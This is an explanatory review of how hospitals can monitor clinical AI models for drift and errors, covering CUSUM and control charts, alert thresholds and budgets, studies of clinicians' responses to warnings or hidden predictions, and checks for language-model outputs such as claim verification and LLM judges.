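Factories faced this problem long before hospitals did. In their paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues borrow a distinction from manufacturing between common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter that any process has, and special-cause variation, which means that something has changed. Control charts, like those the Oregon hospital tried on its rule-based alerts, separate the two by setting limits around a measure's average. The usual limits are:

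average ± 3 × standard deviation

If the values follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% of points from a stable process fall outside these limits. This chart tests each point separately, so it misses ten weeks of slightly high errors if no single week falls outside the limits.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead:

new sum = max(0, old sum + this week's value − target − k)

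The alarm fires when the sum exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift worth detecting, so the sum tends to fall back towards zero when there is only ordinary scatter. The sum can't go below zero, because otherwise a long good period would make it so negative that it hid a later decline.

Suppose a hospital tracks a model's average error each week and wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation. It sets k at half a standard deviation. If the error rises that much, the sum grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches a limit of 4 after about eight weeks. The table compares this with simpler rules. The calculations assume that weekly values are independent and normally distributed, and that the hospital is looking only for a rise.

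| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at the 5% level | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Control chart, limit of 2 standard deviations | 44 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Control chart, limit of 3 standard deviations | 741 weeks | 44 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 119 weeks | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 338 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 938 weeks | 10 weeks |

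Within each method, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay in detection, but some methods balance the two much better than others. The CUSUM with a limit of 5 gives fewer false alarms than the three-standard-deviation chart and detects the rise about four times as fast. Raising the CUSUM's limit from 3 to 5 adds only four weeks of delay and makes false alarms one-eighth as frequent. The three-standard-deviation chart is still useful for sudden breakdowns. If a data feed failed and the error jumped by four standard deviations, the chart would usually detect it in the first week.

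The CUSUM is often used to monitor surgeons' results, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. A fair chart must account for how ill each patient was, so the sum rises more when a low-risk patient dies than when a high-risk one does. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) adapt this idea to prediction models in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. Their chart needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it with a closed model.

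The hospital first decides what change in the odds of the outcome it wants to detect, for example a doubling. Each patient then adds a score to the sum. If p is the predicted risk, r is the change in the odds, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = outcome × ln(r) − ln(1 − p + r × p)

Here are five invented patients, with r = 2:

| Predicted risk | Event? | Score | Sum |
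|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | −0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% | No | −0.34 | 0.26 |
| 5% | Yes | +0.64 | 0.91 |
| 20% | Yes | +0.51 | 1.42 |

In simulations with one patient at a time, the chart gave a false alarm after an average of 234 patients and detected a true doubling of the odds after an average of 37. But one in ten stable runs gave a false alarm within 41 patients.

At this setting, a department that receives 50 outcomes a day would get a false alarm about every five days. Franck and colleagues chose a loose limit, with a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm at each step, to save computing time. In a later test on images, they used 1 in 100,000. Their simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas most clinical predictions are low. Patients who are very unlikely to have an event each provide little evidence, so detection would normally take more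 patients than in the simulation.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if the model stays stable forever. Some newer tests limit the chance that this ever happens. Farran's test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on how each new result will compare with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That is also the limit on the chance that an alarm set to fire at 20 ever fires falsely, whether staff check it once a month or after every patient.

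Farran compared this test with seven other detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The test gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and took an average of 77 cases to detect a sudden change. Adaptive windowing, the method in Vanderbilt's drift detector, gave a false alarm in 0.9% of streams and took an average of 27 cases. When the change affected only some kinds of case at first, adaptive windowing took 115 cases to detect it, compared with 1,919 for the test. But adaptive windowing's false-alarm rate has no guaranteed upper limit over a longer period.

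The Page-Hinkley test gave a false alarm in 99.6% of streams. Franck and colleagues point out that it is mathematically the same as a CUSUM. Farran ran all the competing methods with a software library's default settings, so the result is little evidence of how well a CUSUM can perform with limits set for the data. It is a good reason not to use a CUSUM with the default settings.

Farran's test also fires when calibration improves, and it can react slowly to a change that follows a long stable period. Seasonal variation could raise its false-alarm rate. If a false alarm takes up only an afternoon of someone's time, a hospital may reasonably prefer a CUSUM that gives one every few years but detects problems sooner.

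### Setting limits from clinical consequences

None of these methods determines how large a change must be to matter. In their paper on open questions, Davis and colleagues argue that drift is most likely to affect care when calibration worsens near a treatment threshold. If a model predicts a 40% risk and the true risk is 32%, a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will treat the patient either way. If it predicts 11% and the true risk is 8%, the doctor will treat the patient unnecessarily.

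A hospital can turn this into a limit by asking clinicians at what level of risk they would decide against treatment. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and they agree that treatment is clearly not worthwhile for patients whose true risk is 7% or less. The change worth detecting is then a fall in true risk from 10% to 7% among patients near the threshold. The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.075, so r in the CUSUM formula is about 0.68. Franck and colleagues note that earlier work used a doubling or halving of the odds, but they recommend asking subject experts.

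The same change in odds can change patients' risk by very different amounts. Doubling the odds raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, and a risk of 50% to about 67%. In their work on monitoring treated patients, Feng and colleagues recommend tracking changes in the risk itself, partly because they are more meaningful in practice.

Net benefit provides another limit, this time for stopping. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) breaks it down into the number of patients treated and how often they have the outcome, which amounts to:

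net benefit = share of patients treated × (share of those who have the outcome − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Suppose doctors treat the 20% of patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, and 18% of these patients would have the outcome without treatment. The net benefit is 0.20 × (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.018. If the 18% fell to 10%, the net benefit would be zero, and by the hospital's own standard the model would be no better than treating nobody. A hospital would want to act well before then, but it can't observe this percentage directly when treatment prevents the outcome.

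A limit that makes clinical sense may still be impossible to monitor quickly. To detect a fall from 10% to 7% at three standard deviations, a hospital needs outcomes for about 900 patients near the threshold, which takes 18 months at 50 such patients a month. The hospital can pool its data with others, accept more false alarms, or use data from all its patients by assuming that the error affects them all in the same way. Otherwise it has to acknowledge that it can't detect a change of this size quickly.

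How long an error lasts matters as well as its size. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should treat calibration error over time as a clinical risk and report how severe each bad period was and how long it lasted. An error of two percentage points that lasts a year may affect more treatment decisions than an error of ten points that lasts a week, although the larger error is much easier to detect.

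### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue in their position paper that hospitals should replace informal checks with tests whose error rates they fix in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

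Their proposal arranges the tests for data changes and for performance, described earlier, as two stages, and the hospital goes on to the second only if the first finds a change. If τ is the largest fall in performance that the hospital will tolerate, the second test starts from this assumption:

performance before − performance now ≤ τ

Suppose a model's AUC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.78, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, and the hospital tolerates a fall of up to 0.05. The fall of 0.07 is 3.5 standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly real. But it is only one standard error above the tolerance, so the test does not reject the assumption that the fall is within tolerance, and no alert fires. If performance has fallen too far, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model.

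Dolin and colleagues prefer this to letting a model update itself continuously, because continuous updates need frequent labels and make it hard for a regulator to tell which version did what. They also consider Bayesian methods, which need prior estimates that hospitals rarely have, and conformal methods, which rely on assumptions that hospital data often violate.

They are right that a hospital should know its false-alarm rate before it switches on an alert. There are several objections to the rest:

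- The burden of proof favours the model. A small hospital has too little data to prove a large decline, so its model keeps passing. The hospital could instead require evidence that the decline is smaller than τ, as drug trials do when they test whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one.
- The performance test runs only if the first stage finds a change. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can have little power when there are many variables, so a missed change could mean that nobody checks performance.
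- Most of the tests they list compare one period with another, once. Used every week without correction, they would produce the false alarms described above. The paper mentions methods for repeated testing but doesn't build them into the main procedure.
- They class control charts as "heuristics" without formal guarantees. But a hospital can design a chart for a chosen false-alarm rate. Franck and colleagues aimed for a false alarm every 200 steps on average and got one every 205 to 234.
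- The tests assume that patients within each period are independent. An outbreak on one ward or repeated scores for one patient would break that assumption.

Later work may answer the objection about repeated testing. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) presents a way to convert any one-off test into one that stays valid under continuous checking, apparently without the usual loss of efficiency. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes continuous checking for models that adapt to new data as they run, with an alarm designed to fire only when performance has fallen further than the user allows.

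The position paper contains no experiment, so it provides no evidence that hospitals using formal tests find more failures than hospitals using simple charts. The choice of τ may matter more than the choice of test, and statistics can't determine what τ should be. Davis and colleagues say that how to define clinically acceptable performance is still an open research question.

### Graded alerts and an alert budget

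A single limit has to determine both when to take a quick look at the model and when to switch it off, although a mistake is far more serious in the second case. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. With the CUSUM in the earlier example, a hospital could investigate when the sum reaches 3 and suspend the model when it reaches 5. It would needlessly investigate a stable model about once every two years and suspend it about once every 18 years.

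The limits can also depend on what the model is for. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for overseeing clinical AI, sets tighter drift limits for urgent, high-risk work, where missing a problem does more harm. For lower-risk work, it aims for fewer false alarms and favors correcting an output automatically over blocking it.

Combining two signals can sharply reduce false alarms. Suppose a model errs 2% of the time. Two monitors each catch 80% of its errors and wrongly flag 5% of its correct outputs, and the monitors' mistakes are unrelated.

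| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Alert if both flag the case | 64% | 0.25% | 84% |
| Alert if either flags the case | 96% | 9.75% | 17% |

Requiring both monitors to agree would help less if they made many of the same mistakes, as the brain-scan models did.

Another approach starts from the number of alerts staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) does this for sepsis alerts at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system where a physician assistant can check only a limited number of patients per shift. The researchers calculated the best alert threshold from estimates of how staff respond to alerts. The best threshold differed between two sepsis models with similar AUCs, so a hospital that changes models would have to recalculate it.

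The same reasoning applies to ancillary alerts. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day with a model that gets 2% of them wrong. The monitor from the first table would raise about four alerts a day, one of which would be correct. If the department decides that two a day is the most a radiologist will take seriously, the monitor can flag only the most suspicious 3% of scans, and it will miss more errors.

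Suppose a hospital team manages 40 models, tracks five measures for each, and tests every measure weekly at the 5% level. That is 200 tests and about ten false alarms a week, even if every model is fine. If each takes a day to investigate, false alarms alone would occupy two full-time staff. To get down to one false alarm a month, the team would have to set the false-alarm rate of each test at about 0.12%.

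When there still isn't enough capacity, somebody has to decide what to leave unmonitored. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a fixed order of priority that takes account of how serious a failure would be, how many people it could affect and how quickly staff could detect it. Anything the hospital doesn't have the capacity to monitor goes on a list for the governance committee, and its risk rating stays the same. The framework also reserves part of the budget for random audits, because a hospital that checks only where it expects trouble won't find out whether its expectations were wrong.

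## Do clinicians decide better when they are warned?

A correct warning helps the patient only if the clinician then makes a better decision, but calculations of false alarms count it as a success either way. When Fang and colleagues estimated the accuracy gains from their brain-scan monitor, they assumed that warned radiologists would decide better, but did not test any. Few experiments have tested this with real clinicians. Most are small, and their results are mixed.

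### What doctors thought of four warnings

*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that used mock-ups of software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the software gave an answer and a confidence between 50% (completely unsure) and 100%. If the answer was "pneumonia", it also showed a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model.

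In the first study, four radiologists and four other physicians each assessed 26 X-rays while thinking aloud in an online session of about 50 minutes. The X-rays included unusual cases with and without a warning, and cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Afterwards, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would want each warning in a future system.

| Warning | What triggered it | Who wanted it |
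|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | Confidence of 97% to 99% | Seven of the eight doctors |
| Very low confidence | Confidence of 53% to 55% | All four non-radiologists; radiologists were divided |
| Unusual input | The X-ray looked like a child's, but the model had learned mostly from adults | All four non-radiologists and one radiologist |
| Unusual explanation | The heat map highlighted an area outside the lungs | Three non-radiologists; the least popular warning overall |

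The most popular alert was a prompt for doctors to take the model more seriously. Four doctors found it useful for reconsidering an answer when they disagreed with the model, but two worried that it would push them towards the model's answer.

Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists wanted the warnings more because they rely more on the model and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. A radiologist can often judge the X-ray without help. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess because each group had only four doctors. Familiarity with AI may matter too, since the three participants who knew most about AI gave the unusual-input warning its best ratings.

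The wording of the warnings caused problems. One doctor thought the warning about an unusual explanation meant that the model had reached "some brilliant conclusion". Another disliked the unusual-input warning because it sounded like the AI making excuses. The researchers also tried adding example images or a curve showing how common each confidence level was, but most doctors found these additions unhelpful.

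### Did confidence alerts make radiologists more accurate?

The second study tested only the high- and low-confidence alerts with 33 radiologists. Each assessed nine X-rays with an AI assistant that gave these alerts and nine with one that didn't, in random order. In each set of nine, the model's confidence was very high for two X-rays (96% and 99%) and very low for two others (51% and 56%). The model was right about one X-ray in each pair.

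The radiologists first rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale without help, then saw the AI's answer and rated it again. The researchers measured how far the second rating moved towards the correct answer. The alerts made no significant difference, whether confidence was high or low and whether the model was right or wrong. The radiologists did not clearly prefer either assistant.

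Radensky and colleagues offer several explanations. The confidence figure was visible with or without the alert, and a radiologist can tell that 51% is low without a coloured box. The alerts were also less conspicuous than in the first study. The X-rays were probably too easy, because the researchers had kept only those on which five experts agreed. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants were right on average about seven of the eight X-rays on which the AI's confidence was very high or low.

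Each radiologist saw four X-rays with an alert, so an alert could have corrected a wrong first answer in only about 17 cases (33 × 4 ÷ 8) across the whole study. The reported test statistics also imply that most radiologists' ratings changed by the same amount with and without the alert. The study is therefore weak evidence that alerts don't work, but it does suggest that highlighting a number doctors can already see adds little.

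Both studies used a few hand-picked X-rays, without the patient's history or the option of another diagnosis, and neither followed doctors over time. Warnings were also far more frequent in the first study than they would be in a hospital. The second study left out the non-radiologists, who had wanted the warnings most.

### More encouraging experiments

Radensky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with seemingly opposite results. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 members of the public to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two crowds was larger, sometimes with a model's recommendation. In the animal task, participants rejected 28% of wrong recommendations for unusual cases and 15% for normal-looking ones. In the crowd task, they rejected 41% and 30%.

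But nobody had told the participants that a case was unusual. In the crowd task, they could see that a photograph was dark or blurry. In the animal task, the unusual feature was that the model gave both animals low and similar probabilities, which participants could learn only from a short video about the prediction. Watching the video did not make them more likely overall to reject the wrong recommendation. It seemed to help people with stronger mathematical skills, while those with weaker skills tended to trust the recommendation more. Participants were somewhat warier in unusual cases, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

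Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested an explicit warning in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people recruited online whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model was unsure enough about all 80 photographs to defer to a person, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether participants saw a message that the model had deferred and whether they saw its answer.

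| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Warning that the model deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages in the paper.)

The warning improved accuracy by about three percentage points, and Bondi and colleagues suspect it made people look harder. Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy, because people and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong. A correct answer from the model raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The researchers do not expect these exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts.

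In a more recent trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether pictures of filled medicine bottles matched the prescription. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice. For a randomly chosen half of the pharmacists, the advice came with a chart of the probabilities the model gave to different drugs. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

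| Situation (number of checks per pharmacist) | No AI | AI without chart | AI with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly rejects the wrong drug (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI rightly approves the correct drug (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly approves the wrong drug (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI wrongly rejects the correct drug (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

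Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected patients when the AI approved the wrong drug. But each pharmacist made only two such decisions. Pharmacists with the chart got 25 of 30 right (83.3%), and those without it got 23 of 30 right (76.7%). Across all decisions, the pharmacists without the chart were slightly more accurate.

The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general, since they rejected more bottles whether or not the drug was correct. The number of needless rejections for each extra error caught depends on how often bottles contain the wrong drug. If 15 of every 1,000 bottles did and the AI was always right, then by these figures pharmacists with the chart would catch less than one more error and needlessly reject about 50 more bottles. That might be acceptable if a second check takes seconds and an error could kill. The pharmacists with the chart also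 decided faster.

### Should the system hide a doubtful output?

A system can withhold the model's output instead of warning the clinician. COMPOSER does this for patients unlike those in its training data. Developers often estimate the benefit of withholding by assuming that clinicians who get no output decide as they would have without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. They assessed three patients without a model, then six with a model that gave a separate score for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the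 other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores the researchers had marked as unreliable.

The table covers only those unreliable scores, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment, when the disease was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the disease was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
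| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the missing pneumonia score as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, or the visible scores may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatment increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

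The results favor hiding a bad score more than they first appear to. Hiding the score reduced needless treatment compared with showing it, and left missed treatment about the same. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome Jabbour and colleagues had chosen in advance, returned almost to its original level. The comparison with clinicians working alone is also less reliable, because everyone assessed those patients first.

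A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. By contrast, the check that Olsson and colleagues applied to ordinary prostate biopsies set aside about 12 correct results for every error. Hiding correct results takes away useful help, since the reliable scores raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 76% to over 80%. The study had no group that saw a doubtful score with a warning beside it, so it doesn't show whether warning or hiding is better. In the wildlife experiment, doing both worked best.

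Clinicians may not accept a system that decides for them whether a model applies to a patient. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts thought it safest to block predictions for patients outside a model's scope. The clinicians were divided, and some wanted to judge the scope themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests, while some people in their sixties function like people over 80. The experts also suggested pop-up warnings, but some clinicians expected their colleagues to tire of them or not read them.

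People disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. If someone has entered a temperature in the wrong unit or sent the wrong type of scan, the output has no value and the software should block it. If a patient is two years over the age limit, the output may still be useful, and a doctor who can see the patient may be better able to judge. A sensible rule would be to hide outputs that are almost certainly meaningless and show doubtful ones with a warning. For cases in between, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the output and any warning. The radiologists in the second X-ray study did this, but no comparison group skipped the step, so the study can't show whether it helps.

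### Does hiding predictions make care less fair?

A system that hides uncertain predictions may hide more of them for groups that were rare in the training data. Patients in those groups would then benefit less from the model, but they might also avoid more of its errors.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated both effects with emergency department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict at triage who would die or need intensive care, and at discharge who would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions it classified as likely to be wrong or uncertain. The table gives the AUC for a realistic prediction model, with a range where the three versions of the auditor differed.

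| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

Hiding predictions helped when the model was less accurate than the clinicians and did harm when the model was more accurate. In the discharge task, though, a hospital could have done about as well by not using the model. Hiding predictions did better than both the clinicians and the model only at Vanderbilt, and only slightly.

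To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared errors between groups defined by race, age and sex:

unfairness = ½ × difference in detection rates + ½ × difference in false-positive rates

If clinicians using the model detect 80% of serious cases in one group and 70% in another, and wrongly flag 10% and 14% of non-serious cases, the unfairness is the average of the two gaps, (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07. With the realistic model, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer than showing all of them. But when the clinicians were more accurate than the model, they were either fairer on their own or not significantly different. Of the three auditors, the one that hid predictions based on their uncertainty was most often the fairest.

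The clinicians in this study were simulated. They always accepted a visible prediction of a worse outcome for certain patients, such as the elderly, and accepted it 20% of the time for others. When the auditor hid a prediction, the simulated clinicians kept their original decision. Jabbour and colleagues found that real clinicians may not do this. If hiding a prediction leads to missed treatment, and the system hides more predictions for one group, that group could be harmed even if the simulation looks fair. A hospital that hides predictions should therefore track how often it does so in each group and what happens to those patients.

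### Does the absence of a warning reassure too much?

Clinicians often follow bad AI advice when no warning comes with it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones.

Trust built by earlier good advice can make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%.

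That experiment had no warning system, so it doesn't show how clinicians respond when a system that usually warns them gives no warning. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". If software does flag some predictions as uncertain, its users may reasonably assume that the rest are reliable. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians could come to assume that any prediction they see is correct. If the model then drifted and nobody updated the auditor, they would trust the new errors as well.

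Whether this outweighs the benefit depends largely on how many errors the monitor catches. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and clinicians notice half of them without a monitor, so 50 get through. Suppose also that clinicians correct every error the monitor flags. The table shows how many errors would get through with the monitor.

| Share of unflagged errors that clinicians notice | Monitor flags 80 errors | Monitor flags 20 errors |
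|---|---|---|
| Half, as before | 10 | 40 |
| A quarter | 15 | 60 |
| None | 20 | 80 |

The better monitor reduces errors even if clinicians stop checking unflagged outputs. The weaker one does harm if clinicians notice fewer than about 38% of the unflagged errors, because more than 50 of the 100 would then get through. Fang and colleagues' monitor resembles the weaker one, since it flagged only a fifth of the missed brain bleeds.

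The trial by Jabbour and colleagues could have provided some evidence on how clinicians handle errors that a monitor misses. They write that the system hid every wrong score, but they also report that the scores left visible were only 91% accurate, so some clinicians probably saw wrong scores with no warning. The results don't show separately how clinicians handled those scores. To test whether knowing about a monitor makes a difference, researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same unflagged errors and tell only one group that a monitor is checking the model.

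### What a useful warning says

Microsoft's *Pattern 2D*, a page of design advice for AI products, recommends alerting users to specific conditions in which a system performs badly, so that they can decide whether to fix the problem, supervise the system more closely or stop using it for now. It also advises against giving users too little information to act on or more than they can absorb in the moment. This is advice rather than evidence, but it is consistent with the doctors' complaints in the first X-ray study.

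A clinician needs to know what is wrong, how it affects this output and what to do next. Consider this vague warning beside a sepsis score:

*Caution: model reliability may be reduced for this patient.*

The nurse can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, or whether anything can be done about it. If the cause is an old blood pressure reading, a better version would be:

*This sepsis score may be too low. The last blood pressure reading is nine hours old, and the model has assumed a normal value. Do not use the score to rule out sepsis. Measure blood pressure now and check the new score. If you suspect sepsis, call the doctor without waiting for it.*

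A score that may be too low calls for a different response from one that may be too high, but often the system can't determine the direction of the error. A check like COMPOSER's can detect that a patient's results are unusual without showing how they affect the score. The warning should then make clear that the direction is unknown and direct the nurse to assess the patient as if there were no score.

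When the system hides an output, the message has to prevent the mistake that clinicians may have made in the respiratory failure trial. It could read:

*The model has not assessed this patient for pneumonia. This does not mean that pneumonia is unlikely. Please assess the patient for it yourself.*

Clear wording alone may not prevent missed treatment. Before they could continue, clinicians in that trial had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe" that the patient had the condition. They still missed treatment more often than when they worked alone.

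Microsoft also recommends matching the style of an alert to the possible harm. An old blood pressure reading might need only a note beside the score if the patient is stable, but it might need an alert that interrupts the clinician if other signs suggest sepsis. Before launch, a hospital can show a few nurses a mock-up of the warning and ask what they would do next. If their answers differ, the hospital should rewrite the warning.

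## What changes when the model is a language model?

A sepsis model gives each patient a predicted risk, which the hospital can later compare with what happened. A language model produces text, such as a summary of a patient's record or an answer to a doctor's question, so there is no predicted risk to calibrate. Two very different paragraphs can both be good answers, so software can't simply count how many are correct.

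Comparing new patients with the training data doesn't help much either. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that developers train language models on huge, general and often undisclosed collections of text. Most clinical tasks are probably unlike anything in that training data, so an alert for unfamiliar cases would fire almost constantly. Vendors can also update a model without the hospital knowing.

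A language model's uses are also open-ended. At Duke University's hospitals, staff can ask a system called Scout to find or summarise information in a patient's record. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 46,485 different prompts (instructions to the model) in 80,465 tasks, too many for any hospital to write a test for each one.

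Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. Suppose discharge summaries, clinic notes and patient instructions all occasionally leave something out. Each task may have too few errors to reveal a pattern, but pooling them could show that the model omits facts when the record is very long. The idea is untested, and pooling could also make a problem that affects only one task harder to detect.

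### One note, several checks

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that is easy to miss. An AI scribe, which drafts a note from a recording of a visit, leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Suppose the rest of the note is correct.

| Check | Would this note pass? |
|---|---|
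| Rules on scope | Yes, because drafting notes is an approved use |
| Comparison of repeated drafts | Yes, if every draft leaves the instruction out |
| Comparison of each statement with the recording | Yes, because every statement in the note is true |
| A second model judging the whole note | Probably, because such judges rarely notice omissions |
| A second model looking for each fact from the visit in the note | Perhaps not, because the instruction is missing |
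| Fixed reference cases | Yes, unless one of them tests for such instructions |

If the scribe had invented a physical examination instead, the comparison with the recording would probably have caught it.

### Rules on scope

Software can enforce some limits before the model answers, such as who may use it and which record it may open. Scout works on one patient's record at a time and is not meant to diagnose or recommend treatment. But about 15% of Duke's tasks involved evaluating something or working it out. This category includes risk assessments and recommendations as well as simple calculations, so a rule that blocked all of it would block many harmless requests.

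A hospital can also learn which requests tend to go badly. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict, before a language model answered, whether the clinician would give the answer a thumbs down. On 19 weeks of later use at an academic medical centre, its AUC was 0.72, better than that of language models asked to make the same prediction. Including the user's profession and department improved its predictions.

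At one setting, the model caught 99% of the answers that clinicians rejected, but these made up about 39% of the rated answers, and a filter that flagged everything would have caught them all. Only 1.6% of interactions had a rating. Clinicians may also reject a correct answer because it is too long, or accept a wrong one because it is convincing.

### Comparison of repeated answers

If a model gives a different diagnosis when someone rephrases the question, at least one of its answers is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found this problem in OpenBioLLM, an open medical model, which scored 0.48 for the stability of its answers under rephrasing. MedGemma, another medical model, scored 0.91, but the paper still recommends that people check the medical concepts MedGemma cites. A stability check would miss a model that misreads a dose the same way every time.

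### Comparison with the record

Stanford's hospitals use ChatEHR to answer questions about patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that splits each ChatEHR summary into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the record. In 719 summaries from live use, the check found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

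This check can't detect a fact that the summary leaves out. It would also accept a false statement that the model had copied accurately from an old note.

Scout attaches a source to every claim so that clinicians can check it. During testing in May 2026, Duke's team found that the component that retrieves evidence could fail partway through. The software checked for evidence only once, after that component had finished, so Scout could in principle have answered without any evidence. The team moved the check to just before the final answer, where it runs even if an earlier step has failed, and added two tests that run before every release.

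A citation doesn't guarantee that the model reports its source correctly. In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only someone familiar with how doctors write such notes would have spotted the error. The team instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. No faulty summary had reached a patient's chart.

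### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well judges find errors in clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often eight judge designs gave the flawed copy a lower score. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed facts, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

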